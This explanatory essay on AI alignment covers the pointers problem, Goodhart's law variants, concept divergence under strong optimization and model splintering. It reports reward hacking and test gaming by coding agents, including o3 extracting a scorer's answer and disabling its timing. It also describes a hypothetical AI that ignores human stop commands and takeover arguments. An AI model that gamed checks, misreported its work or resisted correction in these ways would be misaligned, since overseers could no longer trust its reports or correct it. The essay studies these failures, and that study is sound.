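# Whether human and AI concepts still correspond under strong optimization

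## Human values as hidden variables, and an AI's version of them

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. Much of it studies how to tell a system what to do and how to correct it when it does something else. Another part studies the system's concepts. People want happiness, health and honest dealing, and an AI needs internal representations of these things to help with them. Some researchers have long argued that these representations may closely match the human concepts in ordinary life, but will stop matching them once the AI works hard to produce as much of the thing represented as it can.

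A world model is the internal picture of the world that a person or an AI uses to predict what will happen. Someone who hears a kettle click off in the next room and expects hot water is using one. That person could walk over and check the water, but a world model also contains latent variables, which are quantities its owner infers and never directly observes, such as another person's happiness. For example, someone might infer that a friend is unhappy because that would explain the look on her face, her tone of voice and her slowness in answering messages.

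A proxy is something measurable that someone uses in place of what they want. A school that wants its pupils to understand mathematics counts exam marks, because it can't measure understanding directly. Optimization strength is how hard and how widely a system searches for the option with the highest score. A visitor who compares the star ratings of three restaurants and picks the best is optimizing weakly, and will probably get a good meal. A program that ranks every restaurant in the country is optimizing much more strongly, and its top result may be there because of bought reviews. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimizes it, which can happen in four ways.

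### The pointers problem

The alignment theorist John Wentworth gave the difficulty its current form in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He imagines an AI that tries to learn what someone wants by asking them to rank possible worlds from pictures. In one world, a genocide is under way in a country that rarely makes the news. The pictures happen to leave it out, so the person ranks that world the same as a similar, peaceful one. If the pictures do show a few mass graves, most likely in news footage, the person ranks those worlds low, and the AI may learn only that people dislike seeing mass graves on the news.

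The person ranking pictures cared about the worlds the pictures showed. Wentworth's central claim is that human values are a function of latent variables in people's world models, and that the true state of those variables matters, not anyone's estimate of it. For example, a parent wants their child to be happy, not just to believe that the child is. People also care about strangers they will never meet, so they may never learn whether they got what they wanted. More data of the usual kind does not always reveal the true state, since a smile and a fixed grimace can look the same from outside.

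Wentworth makes this exact by replacing the human with an idealized agent from decision theory. The agent's world model is a network of causally linked variables X, most of them unobserved, and a function u(X) gives the worth of each state of those variables. The agent takes whichever action has the highest expected worth, E[u(X)], which is the average of u(X) over all states, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each state is given the action. The agent may never find out the value of u(X), and it doesn't need to work out all of it either. If u is a sum of terms f(X1) + f(X2) + f(X3) + ..., and a decision changes only X3, the agent only needs to compare f(X3) across the options. This is how a person can value the happiness of someone in Mumbai without ever thinking of them. It also makes values hard to infer from behavior, because people's choices don't show how much they value things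 those choices never affect.

When an AI has its own world model, the pointers problem is the question of which variables in that model, or which features of the world, correspond to the latent variables in the human's model, and what it would even mean for them to correspond. The name comes from how such a model feels from the inside. A person's thought of a tree, or of a friend's happiness, seems to point at something in the world, but it is an open question what, if anything, it points at. Finding a correspondence seems feasible for trees, because the pattern recurs all over the planet and examining one tree is informative about the next. Wentworth expects that even an alien with a very different world model could recognize the pattern. The general version of this hope is called natural abstraction, and the theory behind it is unfinished. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) describes "big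 gaps" in the literature. Ghosts are the opposite case, since someone may sincerely value their happiness, but an AI helping that person will find nothing to make happy. Human happiness is presumably an intermediate case.

If the AI plans with the human's world model, it inherits the model's mistakes and predicts badly. But the quantities that the human values may not be defined in the AI's own, better model. Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures of outcomes does not solve this problem. People would have to foresee the effects of each action, and some actions would not fit into their world model, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern one.

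Some of the problem comes from Wentworth's simplified model of a human. A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* replied that real people revise their world models as they learn, and that a value can survive a revision as long as each new, more detailed model comes with a mapping back to the coarser one in which the valued thing is defined. The reviewer also thought the question important but not very novel, and compared it with the "ontological crisis" that De Blanc had described earlier, in which a single agent replaces its world model and has to decide what its old goals now refer to. The reviewer's point about mappings seems right as far as it goes, but it shifts the difficulty to supplying the mapping when one model belongs to a human and the other to a machine.

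### One condition or a cluster of symptoms

Abram Demski's *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) gives a more everyday example than ghosts of a hidden variable that may not exist. People speak of depression as one hidden condition that produces a range of symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that cause one another. For example, bad sleep makes a person tired, tiredness keeps them from seeing friends, and isolation makes them sleep worse, with no underlying condition causing all three.

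A model with a hidden cause and a model without one can fit the same observations. For five symptoms of depression, the model without a hidden cause may need a link between every pair, ten in all, while the model with one hidden cause needs five. Demski suggests that brains posit hidden variables when the resulting model fits at least as well, is shorter to describe, and doesn't take too much computation to run. The variable doesn't have to exist as a separate fact about the world to meet these conditions. But a person who has adopted the variable goes on to care about it, and wants depression gone.

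Suppose an AI tracks every symptom of depression and every link between them, with no single variable for depression, and its job is to help people who can only think in terms of that variable. The AI could go wrong by adopting the goal of convincing people that depression is cured. It could also do the job badly by discarding its better knowledge and working with the crude human model. Wentworth suggests looking for the most faithful translation between the two models and having the AI serve the translated values. Demski thinks this is close but not quite right, because there may be no good translation, and in that case the AI should fail gracefully instead of acting on the best one available.

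Demski's own proposal starts with the person being helped, who need not share the AI's model. It is enough for them to have good reason to believe that the AI's estimate of depression is robustly correlated with the truth. A correlation with their own estimate would not be enough, since an AI could produce that by fooling them. People already trust experts in this way. Demski describes a psychiatrist with a philosophy degree, a research doctorate and a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments. He says one might well trust such a person's judgement of how depressed somebody is over one's own.

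The argument depends almost entirely on the word "robust". The psychiatrist earned that trust by rating patients who walked into a clinic. Suppose a drug company now screens a million compounds for the one that lowers the psychiatrist's depression ratings the most. That compound might cure depression, or it might make patients talk and smile as if they had recovered. We can't tell which from the psychiatrist's record with ordinary patients, because none of them had taken a drug chosen for its effect on the ratings.

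### Hibbard's proposal and the tiny smiling faces

The worry is much older than Wentworth's version of it. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed in the magazine column *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) that machines far more intelligent than people should have one basic emotion, unconditional love for all humans. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their values, so that human happiness reinforced a machine's behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. Hibbard also wanted the machines to predict future happiness, health and wealth. He warned against reducing their values to a single number such as average happiness, which might reward a machine for behaviour that killed unhappy people.

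Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used the proposal as an example of technical failure in a book chapter circulated in draft in 2006. He asked whether a machine with such values and enough power would tile the galaxy with molecule-sized pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) objected in *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to several mailing lists, that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer that reads faces better than any human and would not be fooled by such pictures. He argued in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) that the scenario requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

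In his reply, *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that a result is "foolish" only by comparison with what the programmers intended, and that the machine runs on its code, which may not contain that intention. He added that training would not fix this. A young AI cannot tile a galaxy with anything, so it never produces that outcome and nobody corrects it. By the time it can, human frowns count for little against a vast number of tiny smiles.

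Two years later, in *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky turned this into a general argument about learning from examples. There are 2^65536 black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side. A concept is any way of sorting them into yes and no, so there are 2^(2^65536) possible concepts. However many photos the trainers label, a huge number of concepts will fit every label. Yudkowsky lists a training set of smiles, frowns, cats, a boat and a car, and a later batch that includes galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smiley faces. One concept of a smile includes the molecular faces and another excludes them, but both fit the training set perfectly. The concept a learner ends up with depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to favor some generalizations over others.

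The best-known example in the post is a story about a neural network trained to spot camouflaged tanks for the US Army. It classified a hundred new photos without an error, but it turned out to have learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Yudkowsky never found an original source for the story, so it is a parable and not evidence. In his better example, pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach an AI whether switching off the life support of a severely brain-damaged patient is killing, because nobody in ancient Greece was on life support. The human concept is unsettled here too, and people had to argue about where its boundary lies.

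Hibbard was right about recognition. Present-day language models can easily tell a smiley face made of molecules from a happy person. The number of possible concepts is also a poor guide to which one a learner forms, since real learners have strong biases that often suit human purposes. But one step in *Magical Categories* does not depend on the number of possible concepts. An AI could learn exactly what Hibbard would call a smile. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work. Once it is powerful, it recognizes smiles just as well, but it can also get them by wiring a face into a permanent smile and making copies.

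Smiles are a proxy for happiness, so an obvious remedy is to make the AI's goal depend on happiness itself, the latent variable. Hibbard himself moved toward this approach in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which describes an agent whose goal depends on an unobserved variable in its environment that it must infer. The agent does not know its environment at the start, so the designer specifies in advance how to recognize the variable. The agent learns a model during a training period, and its goal is then defined in terms of whatever in the model matches the specification. This solves a small version of the pointers problem, in a toy world of true-or-false variables where the designer knows what to look for, but nobody has such a specification for happiness.

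Suppose, though, that the pointing somehow succeeds. The AI has a variable for happiness, inferred from far more than smiles, that matches the human concept in every home, workplace and hospital where anyone has checked. A strong optimizer then searches all the actions open to it for the one that makes the variable highest. Would the variable still match the human concept after that action?

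## The argument that agreement breaks down under strong optimization

People who expect the match to fail think the problem lies in the variable the AI uses to choose its actions, even if it predicts their effects correctly. Let H be the human concept, here the true happiness of the people concerned, and let A be the AI's internal quantity that should match it. Both assign a number to each state, where a state is a full description of how things are, including what people feel.

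Correspondence is agreement between H and A over a stated range of situations. In symbols, |A(s) − H(s)| ≤ ε for every state s in the range, where ε is an acceptably small error. Concept divergence is the failure of that agreement outside the range of situations where the AI learned the concept or people checked it. For example, a fever thermometer that reads correctly between 35 and 42 degrees may be useless in an oven, and testing it on more patients would not reveal this.

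Familiar states are situations like those in which the AI learned the correspondence or people checked it. Extreme states are situations, rare or absent among the familiar ones, that an optimizer can bring about or select. The argument then has five premises:

1. Training fixes the AI variable A only through its agreement with the human concept H on familiar states.
2. Many possible variables agree with H on familiar states and differ from it elsewhere.
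3. The AI chooses states by their value of A, from a range that includes extreme states.
4. The highest values of A lie disproportionately in states where A and H differ.
5. Nobody corrects the result in time.

It follows that the state the AI chooses is high in A and may be low in H.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI looks after one person, and H and A both score that person's week on a scale where ordinary weeks score from 0 to 10. The numbers are invented.

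| State | H | A | A − H |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week in bed with flu | 2.0 | 2.3 | +0.3 |
| An ordinary working week | 5.0 | 4.8 | −0.2 |
| A holiday with old friends | 7.0 | 7.2 | +0.2 |
| The week of a long-awaited wedding | 9.0 | 8.7 | −0.3 |
| A permanently unconscious body, wired to show every sign of joy | 0 | 50 | +50 |

In the four ordinary weeks, A differs from H by at most 0.3 and ranks the weeks in the same order. If the AI can bring about only those four, it picks the wedding, which is also the best week for the person. Someone who watched it make choices like this for years would reasonably conclude that it was pursuing the person's happiness. Then the AI learns enough neurosurgery to bring about the fifth state. A has not changed, but the wired body has the highest A of the five states, so the AI picks it and the person's happiness goes from 9 to 0.

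A scores the fifth state so high because it infers happiness from signs such as facial expression, voice and brain activity, and a machine can make all of these signs stronger than any living person's feelings do.

Training would probably put little weight on this error. A common way to train a variable like A is to reduce its mean squared error, the average of (A − H)² over the training examples. If the four ordinary weeks are equally common, they give an error of (0.09 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.09) / 4 = 0.065. If the fifth state has a probability of one in a billion, it adds 50² × 10⁻⁹, or 0.0000025. The ordinary weeks contribute 26,000 times as much, so a very slight improvement on them would reduce the average more than getting the fifth state exactly right.

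The fifth state would probably never appear in training or testing. A training set of a million examples has about a one in a thousand chance of containing it, and so does a test set of a million similar examples. Even if it did appear, it would be labeled correctly only if the labeler knew that the happy-looking body feels nothing.

Developers could add such states to the training data, but they would have to think of them first. *Unforeseen maximum*, a reference article on this kind of failure, contrasts the options the programmer is thinking of with the options the AI will consider.

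Training weights each error by how often the state occurs, but an optimizer picks the highest-scoring state the AI can reach, however rarely that state would occur by itself. The wired body had a one-in-a-billion probability when nobody was trying to produce it, but it becomes nearly certain once the AI can produce it.

### Why selecting for A also selects for its errors

A equals H plus the error, A − H, so picking the highest A favors states where H is high and states where the error is large and positive. Whichever of the two varies more among the options decides the choice. Across the four ordinary weeks, H varies by 7 points and the error by only 0.6, so the ranking follows H. Once the wired body is available, the error varies by about 50 points, so the ranking follows the error. An upward error raises A just as a higher H does, so the AI doesn't need to look for errors or want them.

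This happens even if A is too low as often as it is too high. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article named after Yudkowsky's term for the effect, starts with auctions. Suppose an item is worth $10 to every bidder, and each bids an estimate that is randomly off, typically by about $2 in either direction. The winner is whoever overestimated the most. With five bidders and normally distributed errors, the winning bid averages about $12.30. With a thousand bidders, it averages about $16.50. Decision analysts call the same effect the optimizer's curse when someone chooses the action with the highest estimated value. Searching more options is like adding bidders, so a stronger search tends to select larger overestimates.

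The effect is worse when some estimates are much less reliable than others. In the same article's example, five actions are each worth 10, with estimates typically off by 2, and five are each worth −20, with estimates typically off by 100. Choosing the action with the highest estimate gives a bad one about nine times in ten. Extreme states are plausibly like the second group, since A had no training examples near them.

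But overestimating H does not necessarily lead to a bad outcome. Suppose H and the error are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, and both average zero. Then states with A = 10 have an H of 5 on average. That is half the score but still far better than an average state, and picking the highest A remains the best way to get a high H. *Goodhart's Curse* gives a counterexample of this kind and says that nobody has yet convincingly set out the exact conditions for the effect. The outcome depends heavily on how often very large errors occur. If they are much more common than equally large values of H, the highest scores will consist almost entirely of error.

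So selection makes A likely to overstate H in the chosen state. To conclude that H will be *low* there, one also has to assume that some reachable state has an error larger than any available gain in H. The table meets this assumption because it includes a state with an error of 50 and no state with an H of 50.

### How Yudkowsky and Soares put the case

The best-known recent version is in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute). Much of their case rests on an analogy with evolution. As AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) recounts it, early humans who sought out energy-rich food survived more often, but evolution gave them a taste for sugar rather than a desire for calories. Once people could manufacture what they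 liked, they made sucralose, which is sweet but has no calories. Developers likewise can't directly give an AI a wish to help people, so they reward outward signs such as approval. An AI with more power than it had in training might find that drugging people produces the most expressions of happiness.

In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than …*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might end up liking smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colors, and most likely a mixture of many such things. All of these drives lead to a red barn during training, but they could lead to very different things in an AI that was smarter or had more control over its surroundings.

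The same supplement reports a poll about the human case, which asked whether people would pay $1 for a million babies around the world to be born, each carrying one of the respondent's chromosomes. Genetically this equals having about 21,700 children, but roughly 49% of more than 1,500 respondents said no. The authors warn against taking the poll seriously, since the respondents were not a representative sample and the offer came from "a shady superbeing".

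The evolution analogy shows that a selection process can produce drives that diverge from what it selected for. It is weaker evidence about how far an AI's drives will diverge, because people choose the training data, can test the AI in unusual situations before release, and can retrain it.

The book's argument is broader than the five premises. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect an AI to have one variable that tracks happiness well. They expect a tangle of drives, few of which resemble anything people value. The five premises concern a luckier situation, in which the AI steers by something that matches happiness wherever anyone has looked. The conclusion drawn from the premises is also more modest. According to MIRI, its research leadership would put the chance of human extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response soon, and that estimate depends on many further claims about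 how an AI would gain power.

Joe Carlsmith's essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic, reconstructs the book's argument in steps. According to the argument, current techniques will give AIs a complex set of strange drives, and the world such an AI most wants will be almost worthless to humans. A superintelligent AI could take over the world and get what it most wants, so building one by current techniques leads to a nearly worthless world. Carlsmith thinks this is a special case of an older argument about motivations that are not "exactly right". He grants that if an AI pursues long-term outcomes, has slightly wrong values and optimizes extremely hard, the result is roughly valueless to us, but he disagrees that anyone has to build such an AI.

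### What each premise needs, and where it is open to attack

Premise 1 is that training determines A only through agreement on familiar states. This requires that training achieve that agreement and that nothing else constrain A much. Carlsmith objects that an AI learns from a vast amount of human writing before anyone trains it to behave well, so it may already have the human concepts, and these may then come to structure what it wants. Evolution could not have shaped what humans want in this way, because humans had no concept of genetic fitness until recently.

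Yudkowsky and Soares reply that knowing a concept is different from acting on it. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* gives the example of chatbots that have drawn vulnerable users deeper into psychosis, although the same chatbots will say in the abstract that doing so is harmful. The distinction is sound, since an AI could contain one variable that matches human happiness almost perfectly and choose its actions by another. Only the variable that drives the choice matters for this argument. But Carlsmith's point still has force, because training may well build an AI's motives from concepts it already has.

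For premise 2, *Magical Categories* showed that many variables can agree on familiar states and differ elsewhere. The argument also depends on a claim that is harder to establish, that a real training process would plausibly produce some variables that are badly wrong in extreme states. The drives in the barn example look like plausible candidates. The objection is that the structure of the world may lead most learners to the same few concepts, leaving little room for A to differ from H.

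Carlsmith also argues that people who take bizarre chatbot behavior as a sign that alignment is hard should take the many cases of good behavior in new situations as a sign that it is easier than they thought. That seems fair for moderately unfamiliar situations. But good behavior there is much weaker evidence about states that an AI has found by searching through billions, which are the states at issue.

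Premise 3 combines a claim about what the AI can reach with a claim about how it chooses. The claim about reach seems likely to come true as AIs become more capable. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that good behavior in training is little evidence about an AI that later has an "enormously wider option space". The claim about choice is more doubtful, because the premise needs an AI that pursues its goal to something close to the maximum, and an AI can have a goal without doing that. MIRI argues that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as goal-oriented behavior, but an engineer can spend ten years getting a bridge built without searching for the most bridge-like object in the universe. The main objection to the premise is that developers could build AIs that follow instructions and refuse dangerous actions without ranking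 whole futures by a score.

Premise 4 is that the highest values of A occur disproportionately where A and H differ. This requires A's errors to be large in extreme states and at least sometimes to be overestimates. *Edge instantiation*, another reference article, explains why one might expect this. For many kinds of problems, the best-scoring solution lies at the edge of what is possible, and people may see it as a very unnatural example of what they asked for, or as no example at all. Image classifiers, for instance, confidently recognize familiar objects in some patterns that look like noise to people.

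*The reverse Goodhart problem* makes the strongest objection, which is that the mathematics of optimizing an imperfect measure does not determine whether the errors will hurt people or help them. For any H and A, one can define a mirror-image concept H′ = 2A − H. Wherever A overstates H, it understates H′ by the same amount. In the table, the wired body has an H′ of 100, so someone whose values were H′ would welcome an AI that maximized A. A commenter on the post replied that H′ is more complicated than H, and so perhaps less likely to be what anyone values. But the post's point is that any reason to expect harm has to come from something specific about human values.

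One possible reason that errors under strong optimization would tend to be harmful is that human values need many things at once. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that shares every human value except the liking for novelty, and so gives us the same "best" day forever. They don't expect this to happen, since anyone who got everything else right would probably get novelty right too, but they use it to show how much can be lost when one value is missing. If a good life needs every ingredient on a long list, a random push to an extreme will usually remove at least one and rarely improve them all, so harmful errors are more likely than helpful ones. This argument does not give a probability, and it depends on how sharply the value of a life falls when one ingredient is scarce. If the other ingredients can partly make up for it, the losses are smaller.

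Premise 5, that nobody corrects the result in time, holds if the bad choice is too fast and too large to reverse, if the people in charge can't see it, or if the AI stops responding to them. *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example of the last case. A young AI that knows little about human brains treats a shout of "stop!" as evidence about what people want. Later it scans a brain in complete detail and concludes, by the definition its makers gave it, that people most want heroin. It now ignores the shout, because it is already certain what the definition implies and the shout gives it no further evidence.

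People can guard against this by extending an AI's reach in small steps and stopping at the first strange result, but only if somebody recognizes it. One wired body would be a horror, but it would be one case, and the developers could then change A. In the table, however, the fifth state scores highest because it shows every sign of joy, so a supervisor who looked in on the patient would see a smiling face and hear laughter.

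## How concept divergence differs from an ordinary bad proxy

If a government ranks hospitals by the length of their waiting lists, some hospitals will shorten their lists by keeping patients off them. The unconscious body wired to show joy is similar in that a number improves and the thing people wanted does not. The difference is that the hospital managers know what a waiting list is for, while an AI that picks the wired body may sincerely classify it as happy. Some situations are also so strange that people themselves don't know how to classify them.

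### Four ways a measure stops tracking its goal

The economist Charles Goodhart formulated his law in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant later argued that it covers at least four mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a simple model of each. In these models, someone has a goal G but can't act on it directly, so they keep only the states where a measure M is above some threshold. Optimizing harder means raising the threshold.

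Regressional Goodhart occurs when the measure M equals the goal G plus random noise, as with the overbidding auction winners. Gregory Lewis's *Why the tails come apart* (2015) explains why the top scorer on a measure is rarely the top scorer on the goal. Suppose wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent and normally distributed. If ten people in a population are at least 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, more than four hundred are at least 3 above. Probably none of the ten is also 2 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, but about ten of the four hundred are. Someone 3 above average in intelligence and 2 in conscientiousness is richer than someone 4 above in intelligence and average in conscientiousness, so the richest person is probably very intelligent without being the most intelligent.

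High intelligence does no harm in Lewis's model. He thinks such hidden costs are common, but the pattern appears without them. Regressional Goodhart affects every imperfect measure, but by itself it is the mildest of the four types, because the option with the highest score is still the best one to pick.

Extremal Goodhart occurs because states where the measure is extreme can be very different from the ordinary states where people saw it track the goal. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, grew that tall because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.

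Garrabrant also describes a mathematical version, which these numbers illustrate. Let the measure U and the goal V have a correlation of 0.8, each in units of its standard deviation, and suppose that only points with U² + V² ≤ 25 are possible. When U is 3, V is typically about 2.4. V can be at most 3 when U is 4, and at most 1.4 when U is 4.8, and it must be 0 when U is 5. Picking the highest U from a few thousand random points will therefore do well on V, but picking from an enormous number will give a U near 5 and a V near 0. Hardly any points lie near the boundary, so the overall correlation does not reveal this problem. When language models are trained hard against a learned score, their performance on the real goal similarly rises and then falls.

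Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two forms. In one, called an insufficient model, the measure rests on a simplified relationship that is only approximately right in the observed range. Suppose the benefit of a drug at dose x is x − 0.001x³. For doses up to 3, the second term is at most 0.027, so researchers would reasonably fit a straight line. At a dose of 50, the line predicts a benefit of 50, but the true benefit is −75.

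The other form is a change of regime, where the measure is correct throughout the observed range but the relationship changes beyond some point. In their model, G = M + x as long as M is at most a, and G = M + y above a. For example, the relationship between height and wind speed changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, so someone could learn it correctly near the ground and still be wrong higher up. More precise measurements of low doses could in principle reveal the cubic term in the drug example, but no amount of data from near the ground would show what happens above the boundary.

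Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the measure, or on something linked to it, in a way that breaks its connection with the goal. A teacher who changes the grades in the register raises the measure without teaching the students anything. Garrabrant's example is a person who wants to be taller, notices that basketball players are tall, and takes up basketball. Causal Goodhart can occur even when the person who intervenes understood the situation correctly beforehand. For example, a company may have an accurate model of wind speeds in a valley, then build so many windmills there that they slow the wind.

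Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own. According to a possibly untrue story, British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. An adversary can also act before anyone offers a reward. If a company knows which measure a regulator will use to choose among products, it can make its most profitable products the ones that score well.

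### Chasing a score while knowing better

An AI can pursue an outside measure even though it can tell that this is not what people wanted. The clearest examples come from coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. Developers usually check their work with automated tests, and an agent can sometimes pass the tests without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

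*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do, describes several cases. In one, o3, an OpenAI model, was asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring code timed the program and compared its output with a precomputed correct answer. o3 wrote code that searched the running scorer for that answer and returned it. The code also disabled the step that made the timing accurate, so the program seemed to finish almost instantly. When METR asked o3 whether its plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" 10 times out of 10.

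On some other tasks, o3 consistently judged its exploits to be what the user wanted. But knowing that an exploit was unwanted was not enough to stop it. When METR added instructions to solve one task in the intended way, or not to cheat, o3 still planned to cheat in a majority of runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt described the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences. METR acknowledges that this scenario was somewhat contrived and that the model might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

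Later agents behave in similar ways. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents a written specification and visible tests that checked each feature separately. They held back a second set of tests that combined the same features as a real user would. Every leading agent passed essentially all the visible tests but fewer of the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. The gap probably overstates deliberate cheating, since an agent can honestly build features that work separately but fail together. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes a more blatant case, in which agents setting up software invented substitutes for missing components. They did this less when told not to, but they did not stop.

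METR contrasts o3 with an older AI that exploited the scoring of a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The older system had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented, so it could not have known that it was cheating. o3 could tell that it was cheating, at least in the graphics-chip task. Its concept of a fast program was good enough, but that concept did not determine the program it wrote.

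In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, o3's cheating was an example of causal Goodhart, because it changed the score in a way that bypassed the task. It also somewhat resembles the cobra story, because METR thinks o3 learned to cheat during training that rewarded high scores, though METR's own tests did not reward it. An obvious remedy is to make the AI act on its own understanding of what people want instead of on a score.

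### Acting on a concept that goes wrong

If developers manage that, an AI that chooses whatever scores highest on its own variable for happiness has no test file to edit and no scorer to deceive. But the AI variable A now serves as the measure M, and the human concept H serves as the goal G.

Ordinary noise in A reduces happiness somewhat, as in Lewis's example, but would not by itself make the AI prefer an unconscious body to a happy person. Adversaries could make things worse, for instance by selling products designed to trigger the AI's variable, but the AI can arrive at the wired body without them. Causal Goodhart looks like a better explanation, since the AI wires the face directly and bypasses the feeling.

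Garrabrant's test for causal Goodhart is whether the problem disappears when someone merely chooses among states that arise by themselves, instead of acting to bring them about. Suppose an AI can't operate on anyone and only picks the person with the highest A from a catalogue of everyone in some vast universe. If one entry in a billion is a wired body, a catalogue of a hundred billion entries contains about a hundred of them, and the AI picks one. Surgery makes this state much easier to reach, but A was already wrong about it and a thorough enough search finds it without surgery, so this is extremal Goodhart.

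Either form of extremal Goodhart could be responsible. A may rest on an insufficient model, in which happiness rises steadily with the strength of its outward signs, because the training data included no cases where that stops being true. Or A may estimate happiness very well as long as joyful faces and voices come from nervous systems that feel joy, and neurosurgery may create a regime in which they don't.

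Mathematically, concept divergence is mostly the ordinary problem of a bad measure, except that the measure is inside the AI. The formulas are the same whether the measure M is a number on a server or a quantity in a neural network. Replacing the test score with the AI's "real" concept of happiness therefore avoids Goodhart's law only if that concept is right in the states that the AI will search.

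In practice, concept divergence is harder to detect than an ordinary bad proxy. Nobody chose A, and people can't inspect it as easily as they can read a test file. The question METR asked o3 also wouldn't reveal the problem, because an AI with a divergent concept will honestly answer "yes" when asked whether the wired body is happy.

A very capable AI, however, could probably predict that well-informed people would say the wired body isn't happy. If it can, then it knows that A is a score that differs from what people want, as in o3's case, except that this score is inside the AI. An AI can therefore be sincerely wrong only where it also mispredicts what informed people would say. That should become rarer as AIs get better at predicting people, although o3 shows that an AI can predict correctly and still behave badly. Predicting people's judgments also doesn't help with states about which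 informed people would disagree or have no opinion.

### Concepts that give out

Which countries seem happiest depends on how happiness is measured, as Scott Alexander discussed on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2018. If researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Scandinavian countries come out happiest. If they ask how much positive emotion people feel, Latin American countries do. Australia does well on low rates of depression, and African countries do well on how meaningful people find their lives. Happiness is still a meaningful concept, since everyone agrees that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain.

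According to Alexander, people learn the word from clear cases like the millionaire and the prisoner, in which all these qualities go together. The examples don't determine which quality the word refers to. One child may learn a concept closer to satisfaction with life, and another a concept closer to positive emotion. If the two qualities rarely occur separately, the children may agree on 99.9% of questions and never notice the difference. They disagree when someone asks them to compare a satisfied but unemotional Finn with a cheerful but less satisfied Costa Rican.

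He thinks morality has the same structure. Utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total well-being, agrees with religious and rule-based ethics that people should give to charity and not rob the poor. In his caricature of the extremes, the utilitarian fills the universe with rats on heroin and the believer spends eternity singing hymns in giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He compares this to the San Francisco Bay Area's train lines, which share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland and then split and end far apart.

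Alexander began from Lewis's essay but noticed that the comparison has limits. The person with the strongest grip still has a strong arm, so correlated strengths give the mild, regressional pattern. The believer sees a universe of drugged rats as an abomination rather than the second-best outcome, which is much closer to a change of regime. Alexander adds that the conflict also exists within one person, whose idea of morality is to follow all the train lines at once and who therefore dislikes every destination beyond the point where they split.

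An AI with a perfect copy of this concept would have the same trouble. In the wired-body case, by contrast, people have a firm answer and the AI gets it wrong.

### Model splintering

Stuart Armstrong, formerly a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls the underlying process model splintering. It happens when someone moves from one imperfect model of the world to another and the features on which they built a concept or goal stop working. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), which Armstrong co-wrote, uses the example of death. People once defined death as the heart stopping, which was easy to check and coincided with permanent unresponsiveness and brain decay. Then surgeons learned to stop hearts and restart them. A police AI that kept the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for causing deaths.

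In Armstrong's formal version, a model has a set of features F, a set of environments E where it works, and a probability distribution Q that predicts some features from others. A refinement is a new model that covers at least the same environments and is better by some standard, such as accuracy. It includes a map q from each new, more detailed environment e to the corresponding old one. If R is a reward defined on the old features, then a new reward R* carries it over correctly when R*(e) = R(q(e)) for every e in the old range. But many different rewards can meet this condition.

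For instance, suppose a factory AI earns one point for each red object, and every red object it has seen was also smooth. A reward that counts smooth objects fits just as well, and so does any mixture α × (number of red objects) + β × (number of smooth objects) with α + β = 1. A red, furry object would then be worth 1 point if only redness counts, 0 if only smoothness counts, and α under the mixture. The reward has splintered, because several natural ways of extending it to the new object give different values.

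Armstrong's medical example starts from the same ambiguity. An AI has watched surgeons cut out tumours, and each operation has a score that reflects how many cancer cells were left. If the AI copied the surgeons with a scalpel, it could do little better than they do. Using a laser would remove more of the cancer and score well, but so would dissolving the patient in acid, and the AI has seen neither method.

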